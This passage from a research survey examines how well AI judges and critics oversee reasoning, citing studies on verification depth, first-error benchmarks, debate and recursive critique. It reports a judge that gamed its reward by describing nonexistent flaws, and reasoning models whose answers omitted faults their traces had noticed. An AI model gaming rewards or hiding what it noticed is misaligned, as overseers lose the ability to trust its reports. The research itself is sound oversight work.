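| OR | 95 | 9 | 32 | 32 |
| PHP | 48 | 18 | 15 | 0 |

On IMPLY, most correct verdicts followed a faulty record. This standard is strict, since one illegal step on an abandoned branch makes a record faulty even if the final proof is sound. The last two columns ignore abandoned branches, but the results for IMPLY and PHP are worse there, with only one valid proof among 52 "true" verdicts.

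A developer could use Lean as a filter and accept a statement only if the judge's proof passes. In this sample that would remove every false acceptance, but it would also reject 30 of the 82 true statements. The filter can't confirm a verdict of "false", because the judge's record of a failed search doesn't establish that no proof exists. The judge may have missed an option.

### Why breadth and depth might have opposite effects

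To look for a general cause, Tong and colleagues analysed a much simpler task called transitive inference. The task has several separate branches, each a line of symbols in which every symbol leads to the next. Breadth is the number of branches, and depth is the number of symbols in each. The judge must say whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on pairs close together on a branch and is then tested on pairs further apart. When the answer is "no", the two symbols always come from different branches, so the judge only has to decide whether they share a branch.

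The judges are single-layer transformers with no information about word order. In training, they learn to attend almost equally to all their inputs, so they effectively average the symbols. The immediate judge receives only the two symbols, while the reasoning judge also receives a trace that lists the rest of the second symbol's branch.

Suppose a branch runs from A to F and the training pairs are at most two places apart. To reject pairs from different branches, the immediate judge develops internal units that react when certain symbols appear together, and each branch must include some of these symbols. Two of them can't be close together on one branch, because the judge would then reject pairs labelled correct in training. But A and F are never paired in training, so both may be such symbols, and the judge will then wrongly reject the pair. More branches mean more pairs to reject, which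 pushes all scores down. Tong and colleagues estimate that accuracy on distant pairs falls with the square of the number of branches, and their measurements match this, especially at the longest distances. In 100 networks trained on 50 branches of 10 symbols, the judge rejected almost every correct pair that was further apart than the training pairs.

The trace removes this problem. For the pair A and F, the reasoning judge's input is A and F followed by A, B, C, D and E. For the training pair A and C, its input is A and C followed by A, B, D, E and F. Both inputs contain A twice and every other letter once, so a judge that averages its inputs gives both the same answer. If it is right about A and C, it must also be right about A and F, no matter how many branches there are.

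Depth makes the repeated symbol harder to notice. If each symbol is a list of *H* random numbers and the input contains *L* symbols, averaging them gives *H* numbers whose variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2}{L}$$

when one symbol appears twice. That is an increase of 20% for 10 symbols but only 2% for 100. Since the judge has only *H* numbers from which to estimate the variance, the difference rises above the noise when *H* is roughly *L*²/2, or 50 numbers for 10 symbols and 5,000 for 100. In the experiments, too, the reasoning judge needed about four times the width to handle twice the depth, whereas the immediate judge needed only twice the width.

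This analysis explains the advantage on broad tasks better than the failure on deep ones. The PHP judges failed when they had to write longer traces than they were trained on. In the analysis, the trace always lists the whole branch, so it is exactly as long in the test as in training, and Tong and colleagues assume that it is correct. The weakness that the analysis finds is also different, because a network too narrow for the depth can't learn even the training pairs. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms may be at work in PITA. They also note that their traces are fixed in advance, while many current systems shape their own through reinforcement learning.

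### A network proved correct at every size

Some judges stay accurate on inputs much longer than those they trained on. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained small networks using only yes-or-no answers and proved that they are right on inputs of any size. The networks judge whether one person is an ancestor of another, given family statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". They trained on inputs of 1 to 16 statements. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, first read each statement to identify the parent, and the small network then chained the parent-child links together. In all six training runs, the small network answered every test question correctly with up to 1,000 statements. The language model alone performed at chance with 64 or more.

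The network stores three on-or-off bits for every pair of names in the text. To update the pair (*a*, *b*), it looks for a third name *k* such that (*a*, *k*) passes one learned test and (*k*, *b*) passes another. If it finds one, it permanently turns on a bit for (*a*, *b*). The network repeats this in a loop. Each round can join two chains into one twice as long, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 links. The network trains without written reasoning, but it isn't an immediate judge in the PITA experiments' sense, because it runs more loops on larger inputs.

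Each test depends only on which bits are on and on a few facts about the pair, such as whether both names refer to the same person. A trained network is therefore a finite table, and a program can examine every entry. The proof for each network has two parts:

- **It never wrongly answers yes.** Take any text for which the right answer is no, and sort its people into the first person's descendants (together with that person) and everyone else. This maps the text onto one small template. Any bit that turns on in the text also turns on in the template, so if the network answers no on the template, it answers no on every such text.
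- **It finds every chain in time.** The program looks for a set of bits that appears on single links and reappears on a longer chain one loop after both halves have it. If such a set exists, every doubling of the chain adds only one loop. Extra statements can't turn a bit off, so they can't hide a chain.

Mohsenvand trained 28 networks on this question and a simpler one about who is older. Twenty-three learned the task, and all of them passed both checks. For nine of these, Lean also verified the proof, taking the table of weights as given. The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model reads the sentences correctly.

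A proof can reveal a failure that a test would miss. One of the five networks that failed to learn followed chains one link at a time and needed two loops per link. It was right on all 3,000 random texts when it ran for as many loops as it needed, and on all but four with the intended number. The second check rejected it because, with the intended number, it fails on chains of just four statements.

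Training on short problems doesn't guarantee that a network of this kind learns a rule that works at every depth. Mohsenvand also trained such networks on 2-SAT, which asks whether a set of either-or conditions can all hold at once. Across three runs with a tight limit on loops during training, the networks made only one error on problems with 500 variables. The hardest of these problems had contradictions 256 to 511 steps deep, against at most 16 in training. An earlier network, with more loops available and a higher learning rate, learned a rule that found contradictions up to roughly 24 to 31 steps deep but missed deeper ones. Its accuracy at 500 variables was 55%, against 50% for chance. These are test results, and the proofs don't cover 2-SAT.

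The proofs don't apply to ordinary language models either. A language model works with continuous numbers instead of a few bits, so there is no small table to examine. New text can also change its earlier conclusions, and it applies a fixed number of layers before each token. Its attention is a weighted average, in which each item's share tends to shrink as the input grows. Mohsenvand shows how much this can reduce accuracy on a simpler task, finding the item with the highest priority. A network that used a soft count was right on 42% of sets of 4,096 items, but with the same weights and exact counts it was right on at least 99.96%.

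The method also requires a precise definition of the right answer. Ancestor questions have one, and a short conventional program could answer them without any training. In the cases that matter most for oversight, supervisors have examples of correct judgments but no such definition. The network's design also limits what it can learn. Mohsenvand proves that, however the network is trained, without information about the order of its inputs it can't decide in general whether a set of equations about odd and even sums has a solution.

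Less regular language is also harder. On CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories written by crowd workers, the network was right on 99.1% of stories (1,039 of 1,048) when it received the relations as a ready-made graph. When a language model extracted the relations from the text, the best version was right on 64.6%, and the proofs do not apply to that version.

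## Judging whole solutions and finding the first wrong step

Statements generated by programs allow close control of depth, but developers mostly want judges for less orderly work, such as mathematics written by other language models or the logs of agents that use tools. The judge is often a general language model prompted to check the work. Tests of these judges have the advantage of using naturally occurring mistakes, but they vary difficulty, solver strength or length, and almost never depth alone.

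### Accepting or rejecting a whole solution

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and judges. They drew 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Every solver tried every problem 64 times. They measured a problem's difficulty by its average success rate across solvers, and a solver's strength by its own average success rate. Each judge then wrote out its reasoning and a verdict on up to eight of each solver's solutions to each problem, with equal numbers right and wrong where possible.

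The judges rejected correct solutions more often when problems were harder, in all three subjects and across model families. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they accepted incorrect solutions.

Solver strength mainly affected how often the judges accepted wrong solutions. To compare solvers on equal terms, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The judges usually accepted more than 70% of right solutions whichever solver produced them, and slightly more when the solver was strong.

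Weak solvers make more surface errors, such as contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing answers. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted the same case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge caught the contradiction. When a strong solver is wrong, its solution is more likely to follow consistently from one early mistake, such as a missed case.

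This is a problem for oversight because judges miss the most errors from the solvers whose work people are least able to check. It also means a judge helps weaker solvers more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

The false rejections have a different cause. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answers are often wrong. In a sample of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The problem asks for the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. Two of the six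 balls in Bob's bag are the same colour, and the bags match if he picks either one, so the chance is 1/3. A small solver got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

The solvers succeeded on this problem in only 7.5% of attempts, yet it takes just a few steps, so its difficulty has little to do with depth. But a judge's habit of solving the problem itself and comparing answers would cause many errors on deep problems. A judge that recomputes a 32-step chain and gets each step right 95% of the time will reject most correct chains, even if it could have checked the written steps one by one with few mistakes.

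The same habit can push a judge below chance on multiple-choice questions, as it did on the hard reasoning problems. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every right solution, because the solution's answer never matches its own, and passes about half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

Some of the false rejections may not be mistakes. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as right if its final answer is right, but Zheng and colleagues found that many such solutions to hard problems contain a wrong step. A judge that rejects one of these is penalized for finding a real error.

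Most of these judges reason only briefly. Judges that reason at length are now common, and in an appendix Zhou and colleagues tested two, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in thinking mode. Like the other judges, these two models rejected more correct solutions on harder problems and missed more errors when the solver was stronger. They also accepted more wrong solutions on harder problems.

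A judge's skill at solving helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its success rate as a solver. On hard mathematics problems, with average success rates of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. The models are old, so newer ones may well do better on the same problems. The study didn't vary depth or length, and its judges had no special training on easy problems, so it shows what makes judging hard rather than how far a judge's training extends.

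### What counts as wrong after the first error

First-error detection avoids having to label the steps after a mistake. In the corrupted last-digit chain, for example, steps 2 to 4 are valid inferences from a wrong digit.

Researchers who label every step need a rule for such cases. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows competition marking and counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong, so it would mark all four steps of the chain wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to tool-using agents, but lets an agent recover by correcting the mistake or by moving to a subtask that doesn't depend on it.

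*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, which labels the solution so far instead of the latest step. Once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it does too. For a single chain, this gives the same labels as the competition rule. If a document held eight unrelated chains and the second contained an error, the competition rule would still label the third chain's steps right, but this approach would label the solution "contains an error" at every later step.

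The choice of metric affects what a score means on long solutions. Suppose a 32-step chain goes wrong at step 5 and every later step counts as wrong. A judge that first flags an error at step 7 mislabels two steps, while one that never flags an error mislabels 28. The first judge has much higher step accuracy, but first-error detection counts both as failures.

### From school problems to olympiad problems

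In 2023, Tyen and colleagues used a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake to show that language models could often correct an error once they knew where it was, but were poor at finding it. By the end of 2024, this no longer held for the best models. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, averaged 87.9% at first-error detection on ProcessBench. (The two datasets differ, so the change isn't a measured rate of progress.)

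Most judges did much worse on ProcessBench, especially on its harder problems. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' F1 scores for first-error detection.

| Judge | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 47.9% | 29.5% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Skywork process reward model, 7B | 70.8% | 53.6% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
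| Qwen process reward model trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0% | 78.7% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| o1-mini | 93.2% | 88.9% | 87.2% | 82.4% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that existing process reward models typically fail to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH. The Skywork model lost 50 points between the easiest and hardest sets. Part of that loss may come from the cutoff they used to turn the model's scores into judgments of right or wrong. They chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K, which may be a poor one for olympiad problems. A supervisor who can check only easy problems would have to set the cutoff the same way.

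The source of the training labels seems to matter more. Zheng and colleagues trained the third judge in the table on the human step labels in PRM800K. These also cover only MATH problems, yet the judge held up far better on olympiad problems. Jia and colleagues later trained the same base model on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from a solver's continuations. It scored 9 points below the human-labelled judge on GSM8K (59.2%) and 36 points below it on Omni-MATH (8.1%). The training solutions differ as well as the labels, but the comparison suggests that one judge can score nearly as well as another on easy problems and far worse on hard ones.

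Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why labels from continuations might generalize badly. The labels depend on the solver that wrote the continuations, so they may not suit other solvers' work. The labels also mark a wrong step as right whenever the solver still reaches the right answer, which happens more often on harder problems.

It is less clear how much the judge with human labels lost by training on easy problems. No judge in the comparison learned from expert labels on olympiad problems, so there is no ceiling judge to compare it with. The sets also differ in more than difficulty. Solutions average about five steps on GSM8K and eight or nine on the olympiad sets, and Zheng and colleagues left the weaker solvers out of the olympiad sets, so the errors there are probably subtler.

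The extra steps alone could lower F1 a little or a lot, depending on how often the judge rejects right steps. If a judge passes 20% of wrong steps and rejects 2% of right ones, going from five steps to nine lowers its F1 from 83% to 78%, assuming independent mistakes and one error in each wrong solution. If it instead rejects 10% of right steps, the same change lowers F1 from 62% to 45%. The judge with human labels lost about that much between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, so its drop could occur without it being any worse at checking a single step.

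The experts found the harder sets difficult too, even with reference solutions. Among the wrong solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in 66.7% of cases on GSM8K and 47.8% on Omni-MATH. The team discarded about 30% of solutions across all four sets, mostly because no three of the five annotators gave the same answer.

### Finding wrong steps from final answers alone

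Jia and colleagues tried to train first-error detection without any step labels, using only whether each final answer was right. Their judge estimates, after each step *t*, the probability *pₜ* that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average turns these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

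Training compares this prediction with the final answer's label. The weights favour the points where the judge is most confident of an error, and α controls how strongly. Spreading the weight forces the judge to learn from earlier points as well. As α approaches zero, only the highest probability counts. This seems to suit the task, because one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution, but in an early experiment the judge then learned to give a meaningful estimate only at the last step.

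With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, this method averaged 40.2% on ProcessBench, the highest of the six methods in their comparison that don't use human step labels. Its score was 65.7% on the school problems in GSM8K and 19.9% on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. A judge built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower on GSM8K, at 48.4%, but higher on Omni-MATH, at 29.4%.

The best value of α also depends on difficulty. Raising it lowered scores on GSM8K and improved them on the olympiad sets. A developer who tuned the method on school problems would therefore choose a setting that hurts it on harder ones. (Jia and colleagues tuned it on the MATH part of ProcessBench.)

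### Judges that reason about each step

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called ThinkPRM to write out its reasoning about each step. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its written checks for training, all with verdicts that fully matched the human labels. These checks contain about 8,000 step labels, compared with about 712,000 for the process reward models used as baselines.

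The ThinkPRM paper reports re-ranking results by difficulty on MATH and on graduate-level physics questions. ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on MATH levels 3 to 5 and on the three hardest of four bands of physics questions. The evidence is thin, since the tests used 100 MATH problems and 86 physics questions, or about 20 per level. The problems were also grouped by difficulty rather than depth, and ThinkPRM's training was not shallow, since the solutions checked in its training data averaged 9.5 steps and the longest had 53.

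Training helped partly because untrained judges often failed to give a usable verdict. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model produced invalid output on more than half of the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. It looped, ran out of tokens or started solving the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, its output was invalid about 2% of the time, and its F1 rose from about 5% to 76%. Training also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 72.8% to 87.3% on OlympiadBench and from 67.8% to 85.7% on Omni-MATH. These scores are for yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, so they aren't comparable with the first-error scores in the table above.

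The wording of the prompt changed results by as much as some differences between judges. Khalifa and colleagues gave two untrained models three versions:

| Judge and problem set | Give one verdict | Find the first wrong step, then give a verdict | Give a verdict on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench | 50.6% | 65.4% | 40.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, Omni-MATH | 55.5% | 69.0% | 36.6% |
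| R1-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench | 72.8% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, Omni-MATH | 67.8% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

Asking for the first wrong step worked best for both models, but this isn't a general rule. Pandit and colleagues compared that prompt with one that asks for a label on every step, from which they read off the first error. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error F1 from 52.5% to 62.8% and GPT-5's from 69.7% to 75.7%, but lowered ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2% to 33.6%. They suggest that it makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge is good enough at checking steps. A test of depth should therefore try several prompts at each depth, since the best prompt for short solutions may not be best for long ones.

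Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once their judge marks a step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong. That may be appropriate if the first verdict is correct. But after a false rejection, the judge can reject a series of sound steps, so its mistakes on single steps are far from independent.

### Proofs by stronger solvers

Hard2Verify tests judges on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, so they have no short final answer to compare. A step counts as right only if it is correct and properly justified. Labelling the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step on average.

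Judges that did well on ProcessBench did badly here. At finding the first error, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model fell from 78.3% to 37.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0% to 2.5%. GPT-5 did best with the direct prompt, at 69.7%. The solutions average 9.3 steps, hardly more than the eight or nine in ProcessBench's olympiad sets, so the number of written steps can't explain the drop. The problems are harder, the solvers are much stronger and the marking is stricter. Each step may also contain more reasoning.

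The weak judges failed by passing almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B's scores on single steps imply that it passed about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues examined cases where Seed-OSS-36B disagreed with the experts and found that it tended to accept partly supported claims. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

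GPT-5's scores allow a rare test of whether errors on different steps are independent. On single steps, its balanced accuracy of 86.5% and F1 of 85.8% imply that it judged one class of steps (right or wrong) correctly about 94% of the time and the other about 79%. If its errors were independent, then even with 94% accuracy on right steps, it would accept only about 59% of correct nine-step solutions. Its scores on whole solutions imply that it accepted at least 86% of correct ones. Correct solutions may be shorter than average, but even at six steps, independent errors would let it accept only 70%. GPT-5's false rejections must therefore cluster in a few solutions, so they accumulate more slowly with depth than independent errors would.

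Solver strength mattered here as well. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for every judge to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors are hard to spot in general, not just for Gemini itself.

Higher reasoning effort helped judges more than majority voting did. Moving gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high effort raised its F1 on single steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort verdicts brought no real improvement over a single verdict, perhaps because the judge repeats its mistakes.

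Pandit and colleagues also report that the three solvers judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this test is easy to pass, because a solver needs no skill at judging to match its own step accuracy. If it gets 60% of its steps right and approves all of them, 60% of its verdicts are correct, and any ability to spot errors would raise that figure.

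### Longer work by agents that use tools

Of these tests, AgentProcessBench comes closest to varying length. It contains 1,000 records of agents doing tasks, in which people labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. The tasks come from HotpotQA (questions that link several facts), GAIA (web research), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges, measuring step accuracy and first-error accuracy, which is the share of records in which the judge correctly identifies the first wrong step or the absence of one.

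| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking | 55.9% | 38.9% |

Fan and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate on the longest quarter of records from each source. Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Accuracy generally fell more for smaller open models than for frontier models. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell a lot with thinking turned off but was relatively stable with it on, which suggests that written reasoning can help a judge keep track of long work.

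But longer records also differ in other ways. Harder tasks tend to produce them, and in three of the four sources agents take more steps when they fail than when they succeed. The base-rate trap may also apply, if long records contain an error more often. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of error-free records and finds the first error in 40% of the rest. If the error-free share drops from one half to one quarter, the judge's first-error accuracy drops from 65% to 52.5%. That drop is within the range that Fan and colleagues report, and the judges they examined in detail did lean towards approving steps.

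Comparing the four sources also suggests that length matters less than the kind of task. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking had a first-error accuracy of 69.2% on HotpotQA (about 4 steps per record on average), 49.2% on GAIA (7 steps), 54.4% on BFCL (10 steps) and 65.6% on τ²-Bench (14 steps). It did nearly as well on the longest records as on the shortest. It did worst on GAIA's web research tasks, where judging a step may require knowing how good a source or search result is.

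Many steps in these records don't depend on each other either, because a customer can raise a new request halfway through a conversation. A record with 14 steps may therefore have a compositional depth of only three or four.

Fan and colleagues also trained a judge on 800 of the records, which raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. The same data could be used to test generalization more directly, by comparing a judge trained only on short records with a ceiling judge trained on long ones.

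## Critiques, and critiques of critiques

A supervisor who receives only a score for a 32-step chain must either trust the score or check the whole chain. A critique can point to a single step to check instead. Suppose a critic (a judge that writes critiques) reads a chain of last-digit arithmetic and reports an error at step 19, which multiplies 7 by 3 and adds 1. That makes 22, so the digit should be 2, but the chain has 4. The supervisor can confirm this with one multiplication and one addition, without reading the other 31 steps. If the critique is right, the chain contains an error, no matter how deep the problem is or how often the critic is wrong about other chains.

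A critique spares the supervisor from checking the whole solution only if it points to a particular step. Confirming "The final digit should be 6" means working through the whole chain. "The proof never covers even numbers" falls in between, because the supervisor has to search the proof for the missing case.

When a critic finds no error, the supervisor has no specific claim to check. The solver that gets 95% of steps right produces 32-step chains that are free of errors about 19% of the time. If a critic finds an error in 60% of the other chains, and the supervisor discards every chain with a confirmed error, 38% of the remaining chains are right. That is twice the original share, but most of the remaining chains are still wrong. To learn more from the critic's failure to find an error, the supervisor would have to know how often the critic misses errors at this depth, which is the same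 problem as with any other judge.

### Noticing a flaw and stating it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made critiques a practical form of oversight research in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained OpenAI language models to criticize short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could draw on eight model-written critiques than when they worked alone. For one test, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, which labellers found 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries accepted about the same share of the labellers' critiques as valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so the extra critiques weren't just bad ones that labellers had accepted uncritically.

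A critic can help only with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to predict whether an answer had any flaw, and compared this skill with critiquing. They chose between two answers to the same question, using either the model's flaw predictions or how serious its critiques were after a person or program had checked them. On summaries, flaw predictions led to better choices, and larger models didn't close the gap. The same was true of 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. On six-digit addition and a reading test, critiques led to better choices.

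The comparison isn't quite even, because the critiques had an outside check. The flaw prediction may also have used clues that aren't flaws, such as a writer's style. Still, a judge may correctly reject a deep solution but be unable to give a reason that the supervisor can check.

Current reasoning models have a related problem. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven of them on requests for recommendations that were based on a faulty premise. The models' answers omitted the fault in 27% of the cases where their reasoning traces had noted it.

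### Checking the critique

Critics also report flaws that don't exist. In *Counsel* (2026), people graded critiques that language models had written of agents' work. They judged 60% of gpt-oss-120B's critiques correct on data-science coding and 58% on retail customer service, even with the model set to high reasoning effort. A supervisor who accepted every critique would be misled about two times in five.

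*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger model on programming and visual logic puzzles. In three pairings, a debate between the solver and a critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing from the solver alone. A single critique without rebuttals gave most of that benefit. In the other two pairings, the debate didn't help. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution much less often and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to tell which of these two differences mattered more.

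A second model can do some of the checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to list the flaws in a proof and then score it. At first they rewarded it only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof while describing a flaw that wasn't there. They therefore trained another model on experts' grades of the judge's critiques, and made its grade part of the judge's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. (The second model did this grading itself, so some of the gain may come from critiques that suited its tastes.)

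Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new proofs without human help. The judge criticizes each proof many times, and the second model checks every critique that reports a flaw. If it confirms enough of the harshest critiques, the proof gets their score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof counts as correct. The remaining proofs are discarded or sent to experts. As with majority votes, repetition helps only if the judge's misses are independent. If the judge can never detect what is wrong with one in ten wrong proofs, those proofs will pass however many times it criticizes them.

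Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The solver trained this way reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But the judge had learned from olympiad-style proofs from the beginning, so this didn't test whether supervision learned on shallow problems extends to deeper ones.

### Two kinds of depth

The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judging a model's output from judging another judge's evaluation of it. Researchers can repeat the second kind, with critiques of critiques and critiques of those. The number of layers is independent of the problem's compositional depth. For example, a four-step calculation can have three layers of critique above it, and a 32-step calculation can have one. Adding a layer doesn't make the problem shallower, and it makes the top supervisor's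 task shallower only if a critic at a lower layer has already located the flaw.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding layers of critique makes judging easier. It starts from the common assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. Since a critique is also a piece of work, judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and the same should hold at each layer above.

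In their procedure, two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers, writes a critique and chooses an answer to the original question. A second-order critic does the same after reading two answers and two critiques, and a third-order critic also reads two second-order critiques. Accuracy at every layer is the share of original questions answered correctly. This accuracy doesn't directly measure how well anyone judged a critique, since a second-order critic could ignore the critiques and solve the question.

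The first experiment used only people. Wen and colleagues recruited 32 university graduates and gave them 64 questions in each of five subjects, mostly from Chinese school and civil service exams. The table shows accuracy, with average minutes per question in brackets.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% (18.4) | 58.1% (17.0) | 60.9% (15.8) | 67.2% (14.2) |
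| Mathematics | 66.3% (14.6) | 82.5% (14.6) | 90.6% (15.5) | 93.8% (14.1) |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8) | 78.7% (13.9) | 84.4% (10.3) | Not tested |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7) | 75.0% (16.0) | 79.7% (15.0) | Not tested |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% (16.3) | 84.4% (15.5) | 85.9% (12.6) | Not tested |

Accuracy rose at every layer, and people usually took less time and tended to become more confident. But the third-order gains were only four questions out of 64 in English and two in mathematics. The times also count only the person working at the highest layer. A third-order critique in English took 14 minutes, but nearly two hours including the six pieces of work it built on.

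### Does extra effort explain the gain?

A second-order critique takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the second-order critique itself. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues put the same effort into majority votes at lower layers. Either five people answer the question and vote, or two answer it and three others write critiques and vote.

| Task | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One second-order critique |
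|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Much of the second-order critics' apparent advantage disappears when they are compared with a vote of several answers. In mathematics, they beat single answers by 24 points but a vote of five answers by only 9. Across all five tasks, voted critiques got about nine more questions right out of 320 than voted answers, and second-order critiques got about five more than voted critiques. Differences this small could be due to chance. The third layer did slightly better than the best vote that used the same seven pieces of work, by two or three questions out of 64 in English and about two in mathematics.

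Wen and colleagues also compared each critic with a simple vote over all the answers given in the layers below. The vote did much worse, but it is a weak baseline because at the first layer it has only two answers to count and picks one at random whenever they differ.

### People judging AI, and AI judging itself

The second experiment is closer to oversight. The same people judged work by two Qwen2.5 models on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote the answers and all the lower-layer critiques, and a person was the top-layer critic. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of the AI work that the person was judging.

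| Task and model | People alone | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

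People outscored the AI work they were shown by about 5 points on average at each of the first two layers, but by only 2 at the third. In three of the four rows they did worse with a third layer than with a second, though across all four the total fell by only one correct answer out of 256. English questions took 15 to 18 minutes at every layer of critique, compared with 22 minutes when people worked alone. Mathematics questions took about as long as they did when people worked alone, except at the third layer with the smaller model, where the time fell from 23 minutes to 17.

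The first layer's result is encouraging, since people who would get only 34% of the English questions right improved on a model that got 66%. But Wen and colleagues report no equal-effort voting comparison for this experiment, so a vote among several AI answers might have done as well. They also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. A second sample from the same model won't expose a consistent mistake, so removing those mistakes makes the critic's job easier.

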